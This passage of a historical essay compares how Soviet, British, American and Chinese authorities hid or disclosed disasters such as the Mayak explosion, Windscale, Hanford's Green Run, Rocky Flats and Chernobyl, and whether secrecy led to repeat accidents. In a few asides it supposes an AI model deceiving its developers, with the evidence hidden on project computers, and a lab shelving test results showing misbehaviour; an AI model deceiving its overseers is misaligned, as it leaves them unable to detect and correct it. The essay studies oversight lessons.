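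The Deseret News account shows that Tass reported the accident as part of a short item about a debate in Chelyabinsk over a new nuclear power station, after the local press had covered Nikipelov's remarks. Nikipelov was defending the choice of site. He said that some reservoirs had stayed contaminated since 1957 and that the station would help clean them by evaporating their water. He could hardly make this argument without explaining how the reservoirs had become contaminated.

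Such a debate would have been almost impossible a few years earlier. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, had loosened censorship, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had made people near planned reactors much harder to reassure. The ministry now had to persuade the local population, which it had not needed to do in 1957.

A technical account followed quickly. In July 1989 the Washington Post reported a Soviet description of the accident, and Nikipelov and several colleagues published a paper in the Soviet journal *Atomnaya Energiya* the same year. Specialists could then compare the Western theories with the plant's own account. Kabakchi and colleagues judged that the theories based on indirect data had got the essentials right. That judgment is fair to Oak Ridge but too generous to the weapons-fallout theory.

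### How long each route took

Émigrés did the most to reveal the disaster, although they were not heard for 19 years. Soviet papers on radioactive lakes and soils had been in Western libraries since the 1960s, so a foreign ecologist could have inferred that an accident had happened about ten years before Medvedev did, but nobody had a reason to look. After he published, researchers at Oak Ridge took less than four years to conclude that a chemical explosion had caused the accident.

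Maps were another early source of evidence. By 1979 the Oak Ridge researchers had noticed that about 30 small towns had vanished from Soviet maps of the region, and that canals now carried water around the contaminated valley. Comparing maps was easy once somebody knew which province to examine.

Censors could remove the plant's name from a paper, but removing the strontium figures would have made the research useless. Even if nobody had published anything, the contaminated soil would have kept its unusual mix of strontium and caesium for decades. Evidence that an AI model had deceived its developers would be much easier to hide, because it would mostly be records on the project's own computers. Outsiders would depend even more on people who left the project and were willing to talk.

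Pollock got results from a Freedom of Information Act request within ten weeks, but only knew what to ask for because of Medvedev. The Soviet government took nearly 32 years to acknowledge the explosion. The CIA did not release its 1978 memorandum until May 2009, more than half a century after the explosion.

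## Were Western weapons programmes more open?

The CIA's long silence suggests that democracies can also keep quiet about nuclear accidents. Every government that made nuclear weapons had reasons to hide what happened at its plants. Britain and the United States are close comparisons because each had a serious accident at a weapons plant within three weeks of the Mayak explosion. On 11 September 1957 a fire at Rocky Flats, near Denver, burned through the filters that kept plutonium inside the building. On 10 October operators at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, found that one of their reactors had been on fire for almost two days.

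### The fire at Windscale

Windscale's two reactors made plutonium for British bombs. Neutrons push atoms out of place in a reactor's graphite, which stores energy there, and the operators had to heat the reactor from time to time to release it. On 8 October they heated one reactor a second time, too soon and too quickly, and the fuel caught fire. Pressure to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen, had made a fire more likely. The government wanted it for bomb tests that a test ban might soon stop, and managers dismissed staff warnings that the new loads burned easily. The operators put the fire out on 11 October with water and by shutting off the air.

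About 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Iodine settles on grass, cows pass it into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer, especially in children. Inspectors found it in local milk, and within days the authorities banned milk sales from an area that grew to about 500 square kilometres. They poured the milk into the Irish Sea for about a month. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days, so more than nine tenths of it had decayed by the end of that month.

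This openness was partly involuntary. In *1957: Fateful Year for the Nuclear Weapons Industry*, a talk given in Chelyabinsk, LeRoy Moore (1992), a campaigner against the American plants, says that British officials first told the press that all the radioactivity had blown out to sea, and that their own milk ban forced them to change the story. But Soviet officials also confiscated food, and did so without giving a reason. British farmers and parents learned what was wrong with the milk while they could still avoid drinking it.

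The causes of the fire stayed secret for much longer. A committee under Sir William Penney, who had led the British bomb project, sat from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and reported on the 26th. On 8 November the government published a White Paper based on the report but withheld the report itself. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, said it dealt with a defence installation and that publishing it "would not be in the national interest". According to the radiation scientist Richard Wakeford, quoted in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017), Macmillan was negotiating to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the report identified failings that might have put the Americans off. Cooperation resumed in 1958. The full report became public in January 1988, under the 30-year rule for British government papers.

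The Windscale inquiry was in some ways like the Soviet one. Both reported within about two weeks, and both came from inside the nuclear establishment. Macmillan said an independent inquiry was impossible because all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. Both also blamed people close to the control room. Penney's committee praised the staff's response to the fire and was very critical of the organisation, but the official account given to the public and the Americans blamed an "error of judgment" by the operators. Tom Tuohy, a manager who had climbed the burning reactor several times to look at the flames, later called the officials responsible "a shower of bastards".

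Britain was much more open about the fallout than about the causes. Dunster, Howells and Templeton presented *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957* (1958) at a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, so foreign specialists had an account of the contamination within a year. The Soviet Union took almost 32 years to offer one. But government estimates of the harm from the Windscale fire left out its polonium-210, which can cause lung cancer, until 1983. Before the fire, when a scientist named Frank Leslie found radioactivity around the site and in the village, the authorities kept it secret from the public and even from Windscale's own staff. This suggests that Britain would have said less in October 1957 if the release had been small enough to hide.

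### Hanford's ordinary releases

Hanford, beside the Columbia River in Washington state, was the world's first plutonium factory and the American counterpart to Mayak. The fullest account of what it hid is the *ACHRE Report* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. President Clinton appointed the committee's 14 members, all private citizens, in 1994 after a newspaper reported that doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and he gave them access to secret files.

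Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air between 1944 and 1947, about 34 times as much as the Windscale fire, but nobody banned any milk. Scientists did not yet know that the iodine reached people mainly through milk, so they could not have given the most useful warning, but they did know that it was falling on farmland. In 1946 they wanted to measure it in livestock without alarming anyone. Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, recalled that two security agents introduced him to farmers as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture, with a new instrument for testing the "health and vigor" of animals. He held it over each animal's thyroid while the owner was looking elsewhere.

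Hanford also contaminated the Columbia River. In 1954 Herbert Parker, who managed radiation safety there, warned that parts of the river might have to be closed to fishing. He and others worried about the effect on public relations, and there was also concern that contamination figures would let someone work out how much plutonium the plant made. Hanford published no measurements and gave no warning about the fish until many years later. The security concern was reasonable, since the CIA was trying to learn the same thing about Mayak, but Hanford could have warned people not to eat the fish without publishing any figures.

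Officials did reduce the iodine. They let the fuel cool for longer before dissolving it, waited for weather that would carry the gas away, and from 1948 fitted scrubbers and filters. By 1949 daily releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak. No voter or journalist had asked for this. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the weapons plants in 1947, reviewed safety and decided that wartime risks were no longer acceptable. On the Techa, the worst releases also stopped within months of the 1951 survey. Hiding the problem from the public did not stop either country from fixing it once people with authority knew about it and wanted to fix it.

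### The Green Run

Then Hanford made one very large release on purpose. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making, so it wanted to practise detecting the radioactive gases that separation plants give off. On the night of 2 December 1949 Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, with the scrubbers switched off. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so a quarter of it remains after 16 days and one part in 4,096 after 96 days. The "green" fuel therefore held about a thousand times as much iodine-131 as fuel of the normal age.

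About 8,000 curies escaped, or 11,000 by a later estimate. The weather changed, and the cloud stayed over the district for several days. Contamination on vegetation reached 400 times the level that officials then thought would harm livestock if it persisted. Parker called the risk to personnel negligible, but he wrote that his staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". Mark Goodman, a physicist on the committee's staff, points out that the neighbours were lucky that it was winter and the cows were not out grazing. The planners could not have allowed for this, because they did not know that milk could carry the contamination to people.

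The committee distinguishes keeping a risk to people secret from keeping the purpose and the means secret. It accepts that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret, because the Soviet Union could have used the information to hide its plants. It could not say whether security had also ruled out warning the neighbours. The planners gained little from taking the risk. Air Force histories of atomic intelligence do not mention the Green Run, and a 1952 manual on detecting plutonium plants relied instead on data from Hanford's ordinary operations.

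The secret lasted until February 1986, when the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, released 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years in response to requests from activists. Local reporters and residents found the name "Green Run" in them. Senator John Glenn then asked the investigative arm of Congress whether there had been other such cases, and in 1993 it reported 12 more. Further searches by the departments of Energy and Defense raised the number to several hundred. The government admitted the Green Run's intelligence purpose only in 1993.

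### Embarrassment and lawsuits

American officials often had reasons other than military security for this silence. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* concludes that the government hid information about experiments on people because it feared embarrassment and legal liability and worried that public misunderstanding would endanger its programmes. If military security had explained all the silence, the Western and Soviet cases would look much alike.

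Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project injected 18 patients with plutonium to see how the body handled it. Most of the patients apparently did not know they were in an experiment. When researchers wanted to publish the results, officials classified the draft solely because it might expose the government to lawsuits, according to Goodman, and the AEC's insurance branch afterwards had a formal role in deciding what to declassify. The AEC said publicly that it kept secrets only for national security, but the committee found that officials privately used public relations and liability as grounds too. It also found that public relations was reportedly still given as a reason for withholding details of the injections in the early 1970s.

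Officials tried to keep the American public from learning about the Army's weapons tests at Dugway, in the Utah desert. From 1949 to 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum there in 65 tests of weapons designed to spread contamination. A memorandum prepared for President Truman called the risk negligible and warned that the public might react badly if it learned of the tests too early. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel, was more worried about uranium prospectors, who were searching Utah with Geiger counters. He first wrote that it was imperative to keep them off the contaminated ground, then proposed announcing the tests, perhaps because an announcement would attract less attention than an accidental discovery. Officials refused, and the tests remained largely unknown until 1993.

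The worst case involved uranium miners, not a classified weapon test. The government studied the miners while they worked and knew that radon in the mines was well above levels known to be hazardous. It neither required the owners to ventilate the mines nor adequately warned the men. At least several hundred died of lung cancer as a result. That is more than the roughly 110 cancer deaths attributable to radiation among the Urals villagers, though perhaps fewer than among the soldiers, prisoners and workers at the Mayak site.

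### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats made the plutonium cores of American warheads about 25 kilometres upwind of Denver. In September 1957 a fire started in a production area, spread through the ventilation and destroyed most of the filters. Moore says the plant gave no warning to schools, health agencies, local governments or its own employees. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats* adds that the state of Colorado was not told either, and that the federal government did not confirm at the time that the plant handled plutonium.

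Nobody knows how much plutonium escaped, because the fire destroyed the smokestack monitors. Moore suggests 10 to 225 kilograms from the filters alone, a range so wide that it is little more than a guess at what they had collected in four years. The state health department later paid for an independent estimate. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats* estimated the release from environmental measurements made around the time of the fire, using a model of how the wind spread the smoke.

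The secret came out because of a second fire, in May 1969, whose smoke many people saw. Edward Martell, a radiochemist, and other local scientists asked the plant to test the surrounding soil. It refused, so they took their own samples and found unusually high levels of plutonium towards Denver. In February 1970 they presented the results at a meeting with the plant and the Colorado health department. To show that the plutonium had not come from the recent fire, the plant's officials disclosed two older sources, the 1957 fire and drums of waste that had leaked outdoors for years. The Soviet minister who admitted the Mayak explosion also did so to win an argument, in defence of a power station.

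### Could Hanford's tanks explode?

In June 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that a waste tank had exploded. In the 1950s engineers at Hanford had added ferrocyanide to some of their own waste tanks to make radioactive caesium settle, and left the sediment mixed with nitrates. Hot, dry ferrocyanide can burn using the oxygen in the nitrate, much as the acetate did at Mayak.

That December, critics of the Department of Energy described the danger in a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews*. They wrote that the department had commissioned a study of the treated waste in 1984 and then disregarded the results, and that its five-year plan for nuclear waste did not mention a possible explosion at Hanford. They also attacked its figures for the other plutonium complex, at Savannah River in South Carolina, where hydrogen could build up in the tanks. The department gave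 the probability that any particular tank would explode. If that probability is small and 20 tanks are at risk, the probability of at least one explosion is roughly 20 times as high.

The department also claimed that an explosion at Savannah River would put only one gallon in a million into the air. At Mayak the wind carried about a tenth of the tank's contents off the site, 100,000 times that fraction. The comparison is not quite fair, because hydrogen igniting above liquid waste would probably throw out much less than tens of tonnes of exploding salt. The critics warned that a Savannah River tank could release up to 100 times as much strontium and caesium as fell around Kyshtym. That was probably too high, because they took the strontium-90 in the Soviet cloud to be 11,000 curies when it was about 50,000. Still, the explosion at Mayak was much better evidence than the department's confidence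 that an explosion could not happen. In November 1990 Congress ordered the department to identify the Hanford tanks that might release waste through a rise in temperature or pressure, and to monitor them.

Earlier openness about Mayak would probably have helped. A Soviet account in 1958 would have reached Hanford when the treated waste was new. In 1978 the department still thought such an accident was not credible, partly because it knew so little about Soviet practice. Publishing the CIA's version that year would have made matters worse, since the agency thought a reactor had failed. Oak Ridge published the correct explanation in 1980, but the department still set aside its own study four years later. Information about Mayak seems to have mattered most once it was available to critics outside the department and to members of Congress who could compel an answer.

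### How long did each secret last?

| Event | When those exposed were told | When the public learned | What forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford iodine, 1944–47 | 1986 | 1986, about 40 years later | Requests from activists and reporters |
| Techa releases, 1949–56 | Bans from 1951; no reason given until 1989 | 1989, 40 years after they began | Glasnost |
| Green Run, December 1949 | 1986 | 1986, after 36 years; purpose in 1993 | The same Hanford documents |
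| Dugway tests, 1949–52 | 1993–94 | 1993–94, over 40 years later | A senator's request to congressional investigators |
| Rocky Flats fire, September 1957 | February 1970 | February 1970, after 12 years | Soil samples taken by independent scientists |
| Mayak explosion, September 1957 | Removals from October 1957; no reason given until 1989 | 1989, after almost 32 years | Glasnost and a dispute over a power station |
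| Windscale fire, October 1957 | Within days | Within days; full report in 1988 | The milk ban, then the 30-year rule |

By this measure, the United States did little better than the Soviet Union. It kept the Green Run secret four years longer than the Soviet government kept the explosion secret, and the Hanford documents came out only three years before the Soviet admission. Moore concluded from the three accidents of 1957 that official secrecy and deceit were the same everywhere. That is roughly right about what officials wanted, but it misses two differences in the table. People near Windscale learned of the danger in time to act on it, and people near Denver could find out for themselves.

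### What did democracy change?

The public knew that Hanford and Windscale existed, so residents of Spokane could form a group to ask what Hanford had released. The plant near Chelyabinsk did not appear on maps, and residents who asked about it risked arrest.

Independent measurement made the biggest practical difference. Martell needed only a laboratory, some soil and the freedom to publish. Around Mayak only the plant could test food for radioactivity, so outsiders could not have checked its statements even if it had made any. The prospectors who worried Hamilton never exposed the tests at Dugway, but he had to take them into account.

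Local health officers helped less than one might expect, because nobody told them anything for years. Once the Rocky Flats fire was public, Carl Johnson, a health officer in the plant's home county of Jefferson, studied local cancer statistics and concluded that rates had risen markedly. The plant's authorities disputed his findings, and he may have been wrong, since a rise in a growing city can have many causes. But he was a public official who could contradict a weapons plant and keep the argument going, while doctors in the Urals had to write their diagnoses in code.

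The courts had mixed effects. Fear of lawsuits gave the AEC a reason to hide the plutonium injections, a motive Mayak's managers lacked because no villager could sue them. Later the same liability gave victims some hope of compensation. So did elections. Macmillan had to explain the fire to Parliament within a month, while Slavsky never had to explain his disaster to the public. But Macmillan won the 1959 general election while the full report was still secret, so voters could not punish failings they had not read about.

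The American freedom of information law did most to open the old files, but it came too late to protect anyone at the time. Congress passed it in 1966, 17 years after the Green Run, and nobody used it to get the Hanford papers for another 20 years. It also covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a private company's records, including those of an AI developer, unless the company has given them to the government.

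It is largely true that democratic safeguards worked slowly and mostly after the damage. Families around Hanford had drunk contaminated milk, and the miners had breathed radon, decades before anyone apologised. The delay also damaged public trust. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgement that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. The committee doubted that people like Tom Bailie, a farmer near Hanford who blamed the plant for sickness in every family along what he called a "death mile", would now believe any federally funded study, however good. It also found that similar releases could still happen in secret under the environmental laws of 1995.

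The democracies did better once a secret had started to come out. The discovery of a single test's name in the Hanford files led within about eight years to a Senate request, a congressional investigation and a presidential committee with access to classified papers. The committee held 16 public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses. The Soviet ministry was largely free to choose what it admitted in 1989, and its first statement left out nine tenths of the radioactivity. But the American committee could find only fragmentary records for most of the nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people that it identified, and some possibly relevant collections had been lost or destroyed.

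## Did hidden accidents lead to more accidents?

Concealing one accident can cause another only if someone who could have prevented the second didn't know about the first and would have acted on the information. So it matters most whether the news reached the operators and the managers who could change the equipment.

### Chain reactions at Mayak

Mayak had seven criticality accidents, in which a chain reaction started by mistake in a vessel of plutonium or uranium. Whether a chain reaction starts depends on the vessel's shape as well as the amount of metal in it. Most neutrons escape through the wall of a narrow pipe, but in a wide tank more of them hit and split other atoms. A plant can prevent these accidents by using vessels too narrow for a chain reaction, or by limiting what goes into wide ones. Mayak used wide vessels with written limits. When a limit failed, the liquid foamed or boiled,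 and anyone standing beside it could receive a fatal dose almost at once.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 22 such accidents at processing plants around the world. The two earlier editions published by Los Alamos contained no Soviet cases. For this one, three Russian specialists joined as authors and added 13 accidents at Russian plants.

The earliest accident was at Mayak on 15 March 1953. Two operators were moving plutonium solution between vessels through a vacuum hose. The rules allowed at most 500 grams of plutonium per vessel and required certain vessels to stay empty, to limit the neutrons passing between the filled ones. The crews were ignoring both rules. Somebody had also put five litres of solution into the receiving vessel without recording it, so the operators thought it was empty. After the transfer, the vessel held about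 850 grams of plutonium. The liquid foamed, and the operator beside it felt with his hands that the vessel was hot.

The building had no alarm, and neither man was trained in criticality. They sucked the liquid back, diluted it, divided it between two other vessels and finished their shift without telling anybody. The accident came to light only because the operator who had touched the vessel fell ill two days later and asked for medical help. He had received a dose of about 10 grays. He lost both legs but lived for another 35 years.

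Investigators then worked out by experiment and calculation how much plutonium would start a chain reaction in that vessel. Managers therefore knew from 1953 that the plant's limits could fail in ordinary work and that operators might not recognise the result. On 21 April 1957 a crew in another building was just as unprepared. An operator working with enriched uranium saw a filter cloth bulge and throw out some of the solid it had collected. He put the solid back by hand and began to feel ill within seconds. Nobody understood what had happened until a radiation monitor arrived 15 to 20 minutes later. The operator died after 12 days, and five colleagues had radiation sickness. The crew would hardly have been so puzzled if managers had told them about the 1953 accident.

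Ignorance does not explain the next accident, which happened to the people at the plant who best understood the danger. The plant's managers remembered both earlier accidents and set up a small laboratory to measure how much solution different vessels could safely hold. On 2 January 1958 its staff finished an experiment. Draining the vessel into small bottles was tedious, so they unbolted it and lifted it to pour. The movement changed the shape of the liquid, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it. Three of them died within a week. A fourth, standing 2.5 metres away, later lost her sight.

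| Accident at Mayak | Alarm? | What went wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1953 | No | Crews ignored limits and left a transfer out of the log | One man lost both legs |
| April 1957 | No | Uranium built up after the plant replaced scrubbing with an acid rinse | One death, five people ill |
| January 1958 | No | Experimenters lifted a vessel instead of draining it | Three deaths, one person seriously ill |
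| December 1960 | Yes | An engineer falsified a log | Small doses |
| September 1962 | Yes | A vessel held about three times the permitted plutonium | No significant doses |

The 1960 accident began when the engineer in charge of a shift hid an overloaded vessel from his colleagues. It held 682 grams of plutonium, above its limit of 400, and he changed the log to read 400. He then had more plutonium added at the next stage. But the building now had alarms, everybody evacuated to a tunnel, and the highest dose was about 0.02 sievert. Mayak had two more criticality accidents, in 1965 and 1968. The 1968 accident killed a shift supervisor who went back in after the alarm.

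Without secrecy, the operator who died in 1957 would probably have survived, or at least had a chance to recognise the danger. But secrecy does not explain why Mayak took more than five years to install alarms, because the managers who could have ordered them knew about every accident.

The effect of secrecy between plants is harder to judge. Tomsk-7, the Siberian plutonium plant, had four criticality accidents of its own between 1961 and 1978, and the rules kept its staff apart from Mayak's. Yet by January 1963 it had alarms set to the same radiation level as Mayak's, 110 milliroentgens an hour. Someone overseeing both plants had probably passed on the alarm setting, though the workers may not have been told the reason for it.

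American plants make a useful comparison, because Los Alamos circulated accounts of its early accidents to prevent repeats. The American plants still had seven criticality accidents, six of them between 1958 and 1964. Two people died in these accidents, compared with five at the Russian plants, but nobody has worked out the rates per tonne of material. A Soviet report on the accidents at Mayak might have helped the Americans. In late 1958 a safety committee at Los Alamos let a plutonium plant keep its wide tanks for another six to eight months, because written limits had worked there for over seven years. An operator died about a month later. Such limits had already failed twice at Mayak. However, a similar accident at Oak Ridge that June had already given the Americans much the same warning.

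### Dust from Lake Karachay

In the spring of 1967, after a dry winter, wind blew silt from the exposed bed of Lake Karachay over roughly 2,000 square kilometres, where about 40,000 people lived. By Russian estimates, the release was about 600 curies, mostly caesium-137 and strontium-90, which would average 0.3 curies per square kilometre. The figure of 5 million curies that also circulates cannot be right, because it would average 2,500 curies per square kilometre, and in 1958 the authorities had judged 2 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre unsafe to live with.

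Mayak's managers already had the warning they needed before wind spread radioactive dust from Lake Karachay in 1967. They had been putting waste into the lake since 1951, and in 1957 they had seen how far wind could carry contamination. They covered the exposed banks only after the 1967 event, and workers finished filling in the lake in 2015. Secrecy may still have contributed by removing outside pressure to act. Nobody outside the plant could ask what would happen if the lake dried up, as the chemist Edward Martell could ask about the soil near Rocky Flats.

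### The warnings before Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine exploded during a test. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) attributes the disaster to a flawed design and operators' mistakes, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". The bungling relevant to whether accidents repeat happened before the explosion. Specialists had already measured the faults that destroyed the reactor, in one case on the same reactor, and had written to each other about them.

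The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a safety group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission, led by Nikolai Shteynberg, that had studied the design institutes' letters and calculations.

Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, like Mayak's first reactor, were built around graphite and cooled by water. The water absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the chain reaction speeds up, makes more heat and boils more water. Engineers measure such effects against beta, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay after an atom splits. The delay gives operators time to control a reactor. If a disturbance adds more than one beta, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

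According to the RBMK's design papers, the steam effect was negative, meaning that boiling would slow the reaction. Measurements that began in 1973 found that it became positive as the fuel aged, reaching about five betas. The designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would add two betas at first, and that the reactor would then shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave five betas and no shutdown.

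The control rods had a separate fault. Each absorbing rod had a length of graphite hanging below it, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. This did little harm if enough rods were already part of the way in. Operators measured the absorption still in the reactor as a number of rods, called the reactivity margin. With a margin of seven rods, an emergency shutdown sped up the reaction for the first eight of the 18 seconds that full insertion took.

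The strongest case for blaming secrecy is the accident at the Leningrad power station on 30 November 1975, when a fuel channel ruptured in the first RBMK reactor and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran Mayak and was responsible for the RBMK's design, set up a commission, and by May 1976 its members understood that the reactor's own behaviour had caused the accident. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but none was installed until after Chernobyl.

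The managers of the other RBMK plants never learned the real cause, but they did receive a new rule to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. People are more likely to break a rule when they don't know what it protects them from. Mayak's crews had likewise been given a rule to keep certain vessels empty, and in 1953 they filled them anyway.

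Physicists established the rod fault in November and December 1983, during start-up tests of a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The Leningrad accident is sometimes said to have revealed the fault, but the IAEA's group links that accident to the way a local power surge could feed on itself.

This time the warning reached the other plants. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that the effect was extremely dangerous and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully raised. In February 1984 the chief design institute told every RBMK plant that it intended to set that limit at 150. It never imposed the limit or changed the rods and, as far as the IAEA's group could tell, forgot about the matter. Most of those involved apparently believed that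 the dangerous conditions would never occur.

| Warning | Who had it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling speeds up the reaction (measured from 1973) | Designers, plants and regulator | Nobody worked out what it meant in an accident |
| Real cause of the Leningrad accident (1976) | Ministry commission, Kurchatov Institute | Other plants heard of a manufacturing defect |
| Reactor behaves badly at low power (1980 study) | Design institute | No limit on running at low power |
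| Rods can speed up the reaction (1983) | Kurchatov Institute, designers, a letter to all plants | No change to rods or operating instructions |

The proposed limit alone would not have prevented the Chernobyl accident, because the Soviet commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods. But a letter explaining why the margin mattered might have prevented it. On the night of the test, the crew ran the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 and raised nearly all the rods. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. When an engineer pressed the emergency button, the reactor's power surged.

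The IAEA's group thinks the rods were probably decisive, though a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could also have set off the steam effect. It still blames the crew for breaking the margin rule and changing the test on the spot. An operator who knew that, below the limit, the emergency button could blow up the reactor might have broken the rule anyway, but he would surely have been more reluctant.

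The remedies needed little new research. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the designers announced fixes that included keeping the rods 1.2 metres inside the core and doubling the minimum margin to 30 rods. That August a Soviet delegation explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. It admitted the steam effect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but it did not mention the rods and mostly blamed the operators. Western analysts then found that steam alone could not easily reproduce the surge and worked out the rod effect independently. Soviet experts confirmed it in 1987. The subject was still delicate in 1990, when the chairman of the Soviet commission told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who approved his inquiry had warned of serious political consequences.

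In open societies, too, warnings can fail to reach operators even without state secrecy, as happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake without serious damage. An engineer at the reactor manufacturer had urged the company to warn its customers, but it had sent no clear warning.

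The two countries differed more in how they responded. A presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island within seven months, and the American industry set up an institute to share operating experience the same year. The Soviet Union did neither after the Leningrad accident. The ministry that designed the reactor also investigated the accident, and the regulator was part of that ministry until 1984.

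Secrecy was therefore one cause of the Chernobyl accident, because it kept the Leningrad findings from the people who ran the other reactors. The 1983 warning did reach people who could act on it, but they did not think they had to. An AI laboratory could fail in the same way if a few specialists saw a model misbehave in a test, decided that the conditions were unrealistic and filed the result without acting on it.

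### A rocket, a germ-weapons plant and a dam

Three other disasters stayed secret for 13 to 30 years. Whether the programmes learned from them depended little on when the public found out.

On 24 October 1960 an R-16 missile caught fire on its launch pad at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, when a wrongly set electrical device started the second-stage engine. Crews were repairing the rocket with its fuel still on board because draining it would have delayed the launch, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, wanted to launch quickly. Nedelin and at least 70 others died, and newspapers reported that he had died in an air crash. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, heard the truth the same day and sent a commission under Leonid Brezhnev. The commission punished nobody, reasoning that the guilty were already dead. The designers corrected the fault, tightened the rules for work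 on the pad and flew the missile again within four months.

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet germ-weapons programme who later emigrated, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but nobody recorded this in the log, so the next shift started the machines without a filter. The authorities blamed infected meat, so doctors began treatment without knowing that their patients had inhaled the spores, which makes anthrax far more deadly. The programme moved production elsewhere and expanded it.

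The Banqiao dam in Henan, central China, and about 60 other dams failed in August 1975 when a typhoon brought more than a year's rain in a day. At least 26,000 people drowned, and estimates that include deaths from hunger and disease exceed 170,000. The hydrologist Chen Xing had warned that the region's dams had too few sluice gates, and officials had removed him from his post. After the disaster they brought him back, and the water ministry raised its flood standards and strengthened dams. Dam failures in China, which had run into the hundreds in the worst years, became much rarer.

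| Disaster | Official story | Admission | Did the programme learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baikonur, 1960 | Nedelin died in an air crash | 1989, after 28 years | Yes, within months |
| Banqiao, 1975 | Little public account | Full official figures in 2005, after 30 years | Yes, over the following decade |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Infected meat | 1992, after 13 years | Unclear; production moved |

The rocket engineers and the water ministry had strong reasons to fix the faults, since a missile that burns on its pad is useless and a burst dam floods the ministry's own province. A germ-weapons plant, however, could poison its neighbours and still meet its production target. At Banqiao, the harmful silencing came before the disaster, when officials punished the man who had given the warning.

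### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

Mayak was probably the source of another radioactive release in autumn 2017. From late September, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a product of splitting uranium, at levels too low to harm anyone there. French scientists estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels, less than 0.5 per cent of the fallout that formed the Trace in 1957. They judged that a release of that size would have called for measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the source.

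Wind patterns pointed to the southern Urals. The proportions of different ruthenium isotopes later matched fuel from a common type of Russian power reactor, and Mayak had received a shipment of such fuel about six weeks before the release. Mayak needed unusually fresh fuel because it was trying to make a strong cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy. Fresh fuel contains more ruthenium, which can form an oxide that boils at about 40 °C and escapes as gas.

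At one station in Chelyabinsk province, Russia's weather service measured 986 times the previous month's radioactivity. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, nevertheless denied that Mayak was responsible, and a Russian inspection reported nothing unusual. The Russian members of an international committee suggested that odd weather had carried the ruthenium in from elsewhere.

The denial concealed the location for only a few weeks, but it has kept the cause hidden. Other plants that process spent fuel would benefit from knowing exactly what went wrong. Mayak itself may well have learned from it, since it cancelled the cerium order that December, and the public denial doesn't show that its engineers deceived themselves.

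### China's airlines, and faults fixed in secret

Civil aviation in China is strong evidence that an authoritarian state can learn from its accidents. Crashes of Chinese airliners killed more than 400 people between 1992 and 1994. After a crash at Yichun killed 44 people in August 2010, Chinese airlines flew for more than 11 years and 100 million hours without another fatal crash.

China made flying safer largely by importing a system. One body had both run and regulated the national airline, and China separated the two roles. The regulator modelled its rules on American ones, and American officials and Boeing helped to train its staff. From the late 1990s it required airlines to analyse data from recorders on their aircraft, so it learned of a hard landing or a steep approach whether or not the pilot reported it. This mattered because some pilots did hide things. By 2010 the regulator had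 found more than 200 who had falsified their flying records.

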